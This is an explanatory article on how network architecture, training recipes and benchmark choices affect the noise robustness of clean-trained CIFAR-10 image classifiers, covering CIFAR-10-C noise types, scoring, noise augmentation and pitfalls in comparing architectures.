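# How architecture affects the noise robustness of image classifiers trained without noise

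## What image noise does to a classifier trained on clean images

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the link between pixels and labels from many labelled examples. They often fail on pictures that differ from those examples in ways a person hardly minds. One such difference is random noise in the pixels, like the grain in a photograph taken at night. Noise robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps its accuracy when noise is present. The usual way to achieve it is noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images so that the network learns to cope with it. Networks also differ in robustness under clean training, which uses only images without noise. Part of that difference comes from the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect.

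### CIFAR-10 and the parts of a convolutional network

Much of the research on this question uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, scaled below from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

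Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a Wide ResNet-28-10, a strong CIFAR-10 network at the time, trained on clean images. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was about 95%. On CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test images with a fixed set of corruptions at five strengths, it classified 62.8% of the images correctly under speckle noise, 59.3% under shot noise and 53.3% under impulse noise. Its noise accuracy on these types, the mean of the three, was 58.5%, so its accuracy drop (clean accuracy minus noise accuracy) was about 37 percentage points.

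A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the input values by the filter's weights and adds the products. The results from one filter form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, and a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters. If every input value carries independent noise of variance σ², the noise in a filter's output has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is the filter's noise gain. A filter that averages nine pixels has a noise gain of 1/9. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, as a crude edge detector does, has a noise gain of 2.

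The stem is the first layer or layers of a network, which take the pixels as input. In the Wide ResNet that *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses for CIFAR-10, the stem is a single convolution that turns three colour channels into 16. The stride of a convolution is the step by which the filter moves, and a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the feature map. Pooling also shrinks a feature map, by replacing each small block of values with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). Downsampling means reducing height and width by either method.

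Two other operations, the ReLU and batch normalization, come between convolutions. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, and at test time it normally uses averages stored from training, which come from clean images and can be wrong for noisy ones. A residual block groups a few of these layers and adds its input x to their output F(x), giving x + F(x). The path that carries x around the layers is called the shortcut, and any noise in x reaches the block's output through it unless F(x) happens to cancel the noise. A ResNet is a stack of these blocks followed by a linear layer that computes a score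 for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

### Four kinds of noise

The formulas below come from the code behind CIFAR-10-C, as adapted in the machine-learning library YAMLE. In them, x is one of an image's 3,072 values, x′ is its noisy version, z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, and c sets the noise strength. The code clips results to the range 0 to 1.

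| Noise | Noisy value x′ | c for 32×32 images, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + c·z | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Shot | Poisson(c·x) / c | 500 to 50 |
| Impulse | 0 or 1, with total probability c; otherwise x | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Speckle | x + c·x·z | 0.06 to 0.20 |

Gaussian noise models random error in the sensor and its amplifier, which is most visible in low light. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. When the expected count is c·x, the sensor records a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with that mean, so a smaller c means fewer photons and a noisier image. Impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, models dead pixels and bit errors. At the highest strength, it sets about 215 of an image's 3,072 values to the minimum or maximum and leaves the rest unchanged.

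Speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the benchmark and included speckle noise as an extra type, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main test. The nearest counterpart in a camera is uneven sensitivity across sensor cells, which also causes errors that grow with the light, but that pattern is fixed for a given sensor, while speckle noise differs in every image.

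At the strongest setting, Gaussian, shot and speckle noise all have a standard deviation of 0.10 at a mid-grey value of 0.5. At a dark value of 0.1, the standard deviation is still 0.10 for Gaussian noise but falls to 0.045 for shot noise and 0.02 for speckle noise, so Gaussian noise does by far the most damage to shadows.

### The linear account of noise sensitivity

The simplest explanation of why noise changes a classifier's answer treats the classifier as linear. Suppose it chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input value. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value changes the score by a weighted sum of 3,072 independent normal variables. This sum is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is zero along a flat decision boundary, and an image's distance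 d from that boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. Noise causes an error when it moves the image across the boundary, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Ford and colleagues solve the formula for the distance to the boundary. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the boundary must lie at distance d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and d is about 0.23. The noise vector is far longer, with a typical length of σ√3,072, or about 5.5. The classifier still labels 99 out of 100 noisy copies correctly, even though a perturbation of length 0.23 straight toward the boundary would change the label. This is possible because random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions and only its component along w affects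 the label. That component has a standard deviation of just 0.1.

The error rate also climbs steeply with σ. For the same image, at distance 0.23 from the boundary, the error probability is about three in a billion under the weakest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.04) and about 12% at σ = 0.2. On this account, accuracy over a test set declines gradually largely because the images lie at different distances from the boundary.

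A network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling is nonlinear overall but exactly linear in a small region around almost any image. In that region, w is the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's, so noise robustness requires a large score difference relative to the length of that gradient. Architecture can affect both. For example, if a feature has the same value over k neighbouring pixels, a filter that averages them preserves that value and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k.

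Clean training does little to encourage such averaging. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) broke images and noise down into wave patterns, from slow changes across the picture to changes from one pixel to the next. Natural images have most of their energy in the slow patterns, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all of them. A clean-trained Wide ResNet-28-10 was highly sensitive to all but the slowest patterns when they were added one at a time, at the same total strength, to CIFAR-10 test images. The fine detail in the faster patterns can help a network classify clean images, but noise easily hides it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, models that received only fine detail, nearly invisible to people, still classified more than half of the test images correctly.

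### Where the flat boundary fails

Ford and colleagues tested the linear formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the error rate reached 1% and used a gradient-guided search to find the nearest misclassified point. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the line the formula predicts, for both clean-trained and noise-trained networks. In one ImageNet case, the formula predicted the nearest error of a given class at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

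The formula is exact only for a flat boundary, and with a curved one it can predict an error rate that is far too low or far too high. For example, if the boundary is a sphere of radius 5 centered on the image, the nearest error is at distance 5, so with σ = 0.1 the formula predicts an error rate of practically zero. But the noise vectors have lengths very close to 5.5, so nearly every noisy copy falls outside the sphere. If the error region is instead shaped like a needle whose tip comes within 0.01 of the image, the formula predicts an error rate of 46%, but noisy copies almost never land in the needle.

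Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the linear behaviour also holds for curved boundaries between pairs of classes, provided the curvature is small enough. Whether real boundaries meet this condition has to be measured. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows cross-sections of a deep network's boundary near one image that are flat in one plane and highly curved in others. In most random cross-sections the boundary lies far from the image, which is consistent with the observation that random noise is much less harmful than a perturbation of the same length chosen to cause an error.

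Ford and colleagues also found exceptions to this rule in networks trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to fool them. On CIFAR-10, this training moved the nearest errors further away than the noise results would predict. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network resisted small chosen changes but did worse in noise than the ordinary one. Its accuracy was 78.2% against 96.9% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, and 27.5% against 81.4% when the noise turned pixels black at a rate of 0.2. Earlier work had found that this MNIST network in effect thresholds its input, a sharply non-linear operation.

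So a measured distance to the boundary cannot replace a noise test. Inferring distance from the error rate in noise is safer, at least for images that are already noisy. If that error rate is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from a theorem about Gaussian distributions and holds for any network, whatever the shape of its boundary.

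### Noise augmentation and its limits

Both Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues trained classifiers with noise augmentation. They picked a noise strength at random between zero and an upper limit, added Gaussian noise of that strength to the training images, and repeated this with fresh noise in every pass. With an upper limit of σ = 0.1, this raised the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' Wide ResNet-28-10 from 59.3% to 91.8% under shot noise and from 53.3% to 81.5% under impulse noise, although the network had trained on neither.

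Noise training lowered the same network's accuracy on some other corruptions, from 92.2% to 58.9% on images with altered contrast and from 90.4% to 71.5% on images with artificial fog. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that noise training makes the network rely on low-frequency patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. With a higher limit on the training noise, σ = 0.4, mean accuracy over all the corruptions tested was 74.7%, below the 76.3% of the clean-trained network.

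Training on noise does not eliminate errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks on Gaussian noise of the same strength. At σ = 0.15, the network fitted 99.9% of the training images and classified 77.5% of the test images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The gains can also be brittle. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise reached 57% accuracy on the strongest Gaussian corruption when the noise was added directly, but 10% on the published files, which have the same corruption and differ only by light JPEG compression.

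The best-known evidence against noise augmentation as a general remedy comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday classes, each time with a different set of distortions. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise (a random amount, drawn evenly from a fixed range, added to each pixel), and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight types of image together, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out, reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%.

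However, Rusak, Schott and colleagues later found, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise does carry over to corruptions absent from training. The impulse-noise result of Ford and colleagues had already suggested this. Geirhos and colleagues used quite different conditions. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced from 10% to 95% of the pixels, compared with at most 7% of the values in CIFAR-10-C, and they added their uniform noise to grey images at 30% contrast. Transfer between noise types probably depends on the strength of the noise and the tuning of the training.

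### Four routes to robustness

Noisy training data is one of four ways to make a classifier more robust. Another is to leave the images clean and add a penalty to the training objective. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, start from the observation that noise augmentation is a way of estimating an average. For each image it tries to minimize the expected loss over all possible noise, and it estimates that expectation from a handful of noisy copies. In a space of thousands of dimensions this may take many copies, and strong noise in them harms clean accuracy. Their objective for an image x with label y replaces the estimate with a calculation:

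ℓ(f(x), y) + α · ℓ(E[f(x + n)], y)

Here f is the network, ℓ the loss, n the noise, E the average over the noise, and α the weight of the penalty. The second term penalizes a mismatch between the network's average output under noise and the label. It is a stand-in for the average loss under noise, which is at least as large when ℓ is convex, as the usual losses are.

The average activation under noise has a formula for the first convolution and the ReLU after it. With noise, each value before the ReLU is normally distributed, with a mean m equal to its noise-free value and a standard deviation s that follows from the squared filter weights. After the ReLU the mean is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. This is about 0.4s even when m is zero, so the ReLU turns zero-mean noise into an upward shift. The method passes these means through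 the rest of the network as if they were ordinary activations, which adds about one forward pass of computation.

Alfadly and colleagues made LeNet and AlexNet, two small early networks, about as robust as training on 3 to 21 noisy copies of each image would. On CIFAR-10, LeNet scored twice as high as it did with the best noise augmentation. The score measures how often a prediction stays the same under noise, so consistently wrong predictions also raise it. For that reason, they compared only networks with similar accuracy on clean images. The scores can't be converted into accuracy on the noisy images in CIFAR-10-C.

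The other two routes are test-time adaptation and changes to the architecture. In test-time adaptation, the trained network adjusts to the images it receives, for example by recomputing the batch normalization averages from a batch of noisy images. Architectural changes include a different stem, another kind of downsampling, and wider layers.

Differences in robustness can be attributed to architecture only if the networks share the same training data, penalty and adaptation. In the results above, noise augmentation alone changed one Wide ResNet's score under shot noise by more than 32 points. Other training choices can affect robustness even when the training set contains no noise. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of image operations such as rotations and colour changes, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Geirhos and colleagues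 got better accuracy on uniform noise from 200 passes through the data than from 100. The analytic penalty is harder to spot because a network trained with it never sees a noisy image and so counts as trained clean, but its objective includes the strength of the expected noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's test corruptions but allow training on others, such as uniform noise, so a network can follow the benchmark's rules and still have trained on noise.

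Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tested the effect of architecture by comparing networks with and without a fixed rule by which neighbouring units regulate one another. On CIFAR-10, they trained both versions with the same crops, flips and AugMix, which blends whole-image operations and adds no pixel noise. The rule raised accuracy on noisy images but lowered it somewhat on clean ones. Using the same training recipe still doesn't make a comparison perfectly fair, because a learning rate or training length that suits one architecture may leave another undertrained, and a network that has learned to classify clean images badly will also do badly on noisy ones.

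## Measuring noise robustness on CIFAR-10-C

To compare architectures, researchers need to test every network on the same set of noisy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed such a set for ImageNet, called ImageNet-C, in 2019 and released CIFAR-10-C as one of its smaller versions.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Only three of the 15 main corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). Four are blur (defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each of the 15 comes at five severities, which makes 75 tests. Four extra corruptions, one per group, are for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

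*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, the download page by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), says that each corruption has one file. The first 10,000 images in each file are the CIFAR-10 test set at severity 1, the last 10,000 are the same images at severity 5, and all the files share one list of labels. Accuracy over the three main noise types is therefore averaged over 150,000 predictions on only 10,000 photographs. For a network that is right 65% of the time, the standard error is between 0.12 points, the value if all the predictions were independent, and 0.48 points, the value if the network always got the 15 noisy versions of a photograph all right or all wrong.

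The strengths differ a good deal between the CIFAR and ImageNet editions. These are the values of c in the code that YAMLE adapts from the benchmark's own, from severity 1 to severity 5:

| Noise | CIFAR-10-C (32×32 pixels) | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
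| Speckle | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 |

In CIFAR-10-C, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise doubles from severity 1 to 3, then rises by a quarter by severity 5. Shot noise at a mid-grey value of 0.5 has a standard deviation of √(0.5/c), which ranges from 0.032 to 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C and from 0.09 to 0.41 in ImageNet-C.

The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is as strong as severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C, but ImageNet-C images are also larger. A 224×224 image has 49 pixels for every one in a 32×32 image. Averaging each 7×7 block would cut the standard deviation of the strongest ImageNet-C noise from 0.38 to about 0.054 (ignoring clipping), which is weaker than severity 2 in CIFAR-10-C. An architecture that averages neighbouring pixels can therefore remove much more noise on ImageNet with little loss of image detail, so a gain measured there may shrink on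 CIFAR-10.

### The scores

Let A(c, s) be the share of images a network classifies correctly under corruption c at severity s.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on one corruption | A(c) = mean of A(c, s) over the five severities |
| Mean accuracy | mean of A(c) over all corruptions in the test |
| Noise accuracy | mean of A(c) over the noise types named |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − noise accuracy |
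| Raw corruption error | E(c) = 1 − A(c) |
| AlexNet-normalized corruption error | CE(c) = E(c) of the network ÷ E(c) of AlexNet |
| AlexNet-normalized mCE | mean of CE(c) over the 15 main corruptions |

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. In Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise and a clean-trained ResNet-50 misclassified 70.7%, so the ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 80%. Under changed brightness, AlexNet's raw error was 56.5%. One percentage point of raw error therefore adds 1.1 points to the normalized score for Gaussian noise and 1.8 points to the score for brightness, so the mCE gives noise comparatively little weight.

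The errors can be divided by those of any baseline, as Hendrycks and Dietterich remark, and researchers have used several on CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues divided by the errors of their own clean-trained Wide ResNet. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) uses a baseline trained with only flips and crops, while *AugMix* (2019) reports the average raw error without dividing. Two networks with the same mCE in different papers may therefore perform quite differently.

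Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy networks lose to corruption instead of their error on corrupted images. The ResNet-50 of 2019 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The companion set CIFAR-10-P tests how often a prediction changes under slight perturbation.

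Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C depends on which corruptions and severities are included. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both averaged over 15 corruptions, but they replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) averages accuracy over 15 corruptions and all five severities. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5 in all its CIFAR-10-C experiments, a common practice in research on test-time adaptation. The choice of severity can make a large difference, as with the clean-trained Wide ResNet of Yin and colleagues, which scored 74.3% on fog at severity 5 and 90.0% on fog averaged over the five severities.

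Different scores can also pick different winners. Take two of the networks that Yin and colleagues tested in 2019, one trained clean and one trained adversarially, and just two corruptions:

| | Clean-trained | Adversarially trained | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, brightness | 5.1% | 13.0% | 2.55 |
| Raw error, impulse noise | 45.7% | 31.2% | 0.68 |
| Mean raw error | 25.4% | 22.1% | |
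| mCE (clean-trained network = 100%) | 100% | 162% | |

Across impulse noise and changed brightness, the adversarially trained network has a better mean error than the clean-trained network but a much worse mCE. Its error rate was 14.5 points lower under impulse noise and 7.9 points higher under changed brightness. mCE divides each error rate by the clean-trained network's, which was so low under changed brightness that the 7.9 points became a large relative increase. Over all 15 corruptions, the adversarially trained network also had higher mean accuracy (81.0% against 77.3%) but worse mCE (108% against 100%).

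### What noise augmentation buys

The same table of results provides a reference for judging architectural changes. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 in several ways, always with flips and crops. Noise augmentation added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. They removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment because the benchmark tests those directly. Two more networks had a fixed filter before the first layer, either a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes across the picture, or a high-pass filter, which removes the slowest ones. Noise accuracy is the mean over speckle, shot and impulse noise, and mCE is relative to the clean-trained network. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in points.

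| Wide ResNet-28-10 (2019) | Clean accuracy | Speckle | Shot | Impulse | Noise accuracy | Drop | Mean of 15 corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 96.3 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 64.1 | 32.1 | 77.3 | 100 |
| Noise augmentation | 93.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 4.7 | 82.9 | 98 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 | 9.5 | 81.0 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 | 15.2 | 86.1 | 64 |
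| Low-pass filter in front | 92.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 22.5 | 83.0 | 89 |
| High-pass filter in front | 93.8 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 36.2 | 48.7 | 45.1 | 67.5 | 144 |

Noise augmentation raised noise accuracy by about 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. This is close to the best one could expect of the network, because the test noise resembled the training noise. Even at full strength, shot and speckle noise on a mid-grey pixel are no stronger than the strongest training noise. Yin and colleagues also trained on all the corruptions they could generate except the one they tested on. Noise accuracy reached 92.4%, only about three points higher, even though the training had included the other noise types.

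The accuracy drop can mislead. Adversarial training had a smaller drop than AutoAugment, 9.5 points against 15.2, but its noise accuracy was lower, 77.8% against 81.7%. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy almost ten points lower.

The low-pass filter is the closest thing in the table to a change of architecture. It passes a 15×15 block of the 32×32 frequencies in each colour channel. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so only about 22% of its variance gets through, which more than halves its standard deviation. Yet noise accuracy rose by less than six points, and clean accuracy fell by almost four. One reason for the small gain is probably that the filter still passes many frequencies to which a clean-trained network is sensitive. The filter helped far more against blur, raising accuracy on frosted-glass blur, for example, from 56.8% to 87.7%. As a result,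 the filtered network matched the noise-trained one in mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions (83.0% and 82.9%) while trailing it by 19 points in noise accuracy, so the mean is not a reliable guide to noise robustness.

On ImageNet the gains from noise augmentation were larger still. In 2020, Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on clean images and continued training it with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. When they drew the standard deviation from the five values ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 29% to 67% on Gaussian noise, from 27% to 65% on shot noise and from 24% to 64% on impulse noise. Clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%. With a single standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy was somewhat lower on noise (57% to 59%) but higher on the other 12 corruptions, where it went from 42.3% to 47.1%. They put the full ImageNet-C scores of these networks in brackets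 because the test contains the noise used in training. To avoid that overlap, they also trained one network on speckle noise, which is not among the main 15 corruptions, and it reached 55% on Gaussian noise.

In the same results, a ResNet-50 with smoothing filters built into its downsampling, trained without noise, scored 36%, 34% and 30% on the three noise types, about seven points above the ordinary network on average. AugMix, also without noise, scored 41%, 41% and 38%. Both are far below the 64% to 67% achieved with noise augmentation.

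Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, tested how much noisy training data a ResNet-18 needs on CIFAR-10. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the training images and repeated every setting ten times. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur, each at three strengths. After training on clean images alone, the network classified only about 25% of the test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise affected a fifth of their pixels. With noise in 10% to 20% of the training images, its accuracy on these noisy test images was about 91%, and its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. For Gaussian noise, corrupting 5% of the training images was enough for a large improvement.

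Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used their own noise levels, not those of CIFAR-10-C, and tested each network on the type and strength of noise in its training set. The experiment shows that a network can learn to handle a particular noise from a small share of noisy training images, but it doesn't test how well the network would handle other noise. In comparisons of architecture, training with even one noisy image in 20 is therefore not equivalent to clean training.

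### The Fourier heat map

Scores give the amount of accuracy lost to noise but not which part of the noise does the damage. For that, Yin and colleagues used a Fourier heat map, a picture of a network's sensitivity to each frequency. The frequency of a wave pattern is its number of cycles across and down the picture, and the method tests the patterns one at a time:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and build the wave pattern U for it, a 32×32 grid of values scaled to have length 1.
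2. Add the pattern to a test image, giving x + r·v·U. The number v is the size of the disturbance and stays the same throughout, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own disturbance.
3. Do this to 1,000 test images, classify them and record the error rate.
4. Colour the square at position (i, j) of a grid according to that error rate, then move on to the next frequency.

The lowest-frequency patterns are at the centre of the grid and the highest-frequency ones are at the edges. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation length v was 4, the same order as the typical length of the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, about 5.5. Noise augmentation and adversarial training removed most of the clean-trained network's error at high frequencies, but they also shrank the small area of low error at the centre.

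Networks are nonlinear, so the error on noise, which contains all the waves at once, is not the sum of the errors on single waves. Yin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with random noise filtered to a band of frequencies and scaled to a fixed length of 8. When the noise occupied only a 3×3 block of the lowest frequencies, the clean-trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two. When the noise was confined to high frequencies, the clean-trained network had a much higher error rate than the others.

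The same trade-off appears in CIFAR-10-C. Each corruption changes the clean images, and the share of that change in high frequencies is large for noise and small for fog and contrast changes. Noise augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter all produce larger gains on corruptions where this share is larger. The low-pass filter, which involves no new training data, lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. An architecture that resists noise by smoothing its input should be expected to lose accuracy on these corruptions too, so a study that reports only noise accuracy may miss the loss.

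Yin and colleagues found a limit to the frequency account. They built random noise with the same average spectrum as the fog corruption and trained on it, expecting better accuracy on fog. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, where natural images carry most of their information. Some methods avoid the trade-off between corruption types. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), adversarial training with perturbations of limited length improved accuracy on every type of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, while Gaussian noise augmentation again reduced accuracy on the weather and digital types.

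### What spoils a comparison of architectures

The training recipe is the biggest confounder when comparing architectures. *AugMix* tests the same architectures under seven recipes, none of which add random noise. With standard flips and crops, the raw corruption error averaged over the benchmark was 26.9% for a Wide ResNet and 30.7% for a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Training with the AugMix method reduced these errors to 11.2% and 12.7%. This change lowered error by 16 to 18 points, while the two networks differed by less than 4 points under either recipe. The Wide ResNet had the lower error under all seven recipes, but its lead ranged from 1.4 points under adversarial training to 6.4 under CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

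Some of that benefit is specific to the benchmark, because augmentations help most on corruptions that resemble them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) tested this on ten other corruptions, including brown noise, checkerboard patterns and sparkles. A network trained with AugMix had a raw error of 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on the other ten corruptions. With AutoAugment, the errors were 19.4% and 21.0%, so AugMix's lead fell from more than eight points to five.

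Selecting a checkpoint, the saved state of the network at some point in training, is a less obvious source of error. If noise accuracy varies from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of 20 epochs would add nearly two points on average, assuming the variations are independent. An architecture whose accuracy varies more would gain more. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues avoided this by holding out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on those. Applying the noise code to held-out training images would also solve the problem. The extra corruptions of CIFAR-10-C do not fully solve it, since even the speckle file is made from the test photographs.

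Changing the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images, can shift accuracy by about as much as many published differences between architectures. *NoisyMix* (2022) trained five ResNet-18 networks the same way with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and their mean accuracies on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 79.7% to 80.9%. Noise accuracy probably varies more because it averages over fewer corruptions. Results differ more between laboratories. Ford and colleagues reported a noise accuracy of 58.5% for a clean-trained Wide ResNet-28-10, while Yin and colleagues reported 64.1% for the same architecture on the same three noise types in the same year. On the contrast corruption, the network of Ford and colleagues was more accurate, at 92.2% against 82.3%. A new architecture that scores five points higher than a number copied from an older paper may therefore have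 no real advantage.

The same problem occurs on ImageNet-C. According to the benchmark's README, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, the ResNet-50 baseline has an mCE of 76.7%, but the Patch Gaussian researchers' own ResNet-50 had 80.6%. Their best listed result, 74.3%, is therefore about six points better than their own baseline but only about two points better than the one on the leaderboard.

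Clipping the noise can matter as much, but rounding it is harmless. The CIFAR-10-C download is 2.9 GB, which matches 19 files of 50,000 images at one byte per value, so each value is one of 256 levels. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most 0.002, while the weakest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. Clipping has a larger effect. On a black pixel, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 is clipped at zero half the time, which leaves noise with a mean of +0.04 and a standard deviation of only 0.058. This makes dark areas brighter on average, so a test with unclipped noise is not equivalent. In ImageNet-C, clipping affects even mid-grey pixels, about 19% of which hit one end of the range at severity 5.

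Adding noise on the wrong scale is a worse error. Most training code subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Noise of 0.1 added after this step is about 0.02 on the original scale, which is weaker than the mildest CIFAR-10-C setting. Rusak and colleagues add noise before this step and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. The JPEG compression of ImageNet-C probably also lowers the scores of clean-trained networks. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 29% accuracy under Gaussian noise on the stored files, while Yin and colleagues, who applied the noise in memory, got 45% from a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy. The README includes a request to use the stored files so that everyone runs the same test.

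Unequal clean accuracy is the hardest problem to remove, because it is partly a result of the architecture. A CIFAR-10 network with 60% clean accuracy can lose at most 50 points before it reaches chance (10%), while one with 95% can lose 85, so less accurate networks tend to have smaller drops. Noise accuracy has the opposite bias, because anything that improves a classifier in general tends to raise it. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images. Reporting clean accuracy, noise accuracy and the drop together lets a reader see whether networks differ in general accuracy or in robustness to noise. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of networks with nearly equal clean accuracy.

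### Settings to hold fixed

A comparison that isolates architecture on CIFAR-10-C would keep these the same for every network:

- The training images and every augmentation, by name, with no noise in any of them and no penalty in the objective that refers to noise.
- The optimizer, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs, or else an equal budget for tuning them on clean held-out images.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, which should be either the last epoch or the best one on held-out training images.
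- At least five seeds per network, with the spread reported next to the mean.
- The stored CIFAR-10-C files, all five severities, and a stated list of noise types.
- Batch normalization with the averages stored from clean training, unless adaptation to the noisy images is itself under study.

The tuning budget deserves more care than it usually gets, since training length alone can change the result. The baseline ResNet-18 of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.9% after 100 epochs and 94.2% after 200. Tuning each network separately is fairer than using identical settings, but it can tempt researchers to tune on noisy validation images. Those who do are selecting for noise robustness and can no longer attribute the whole gain to the layers.

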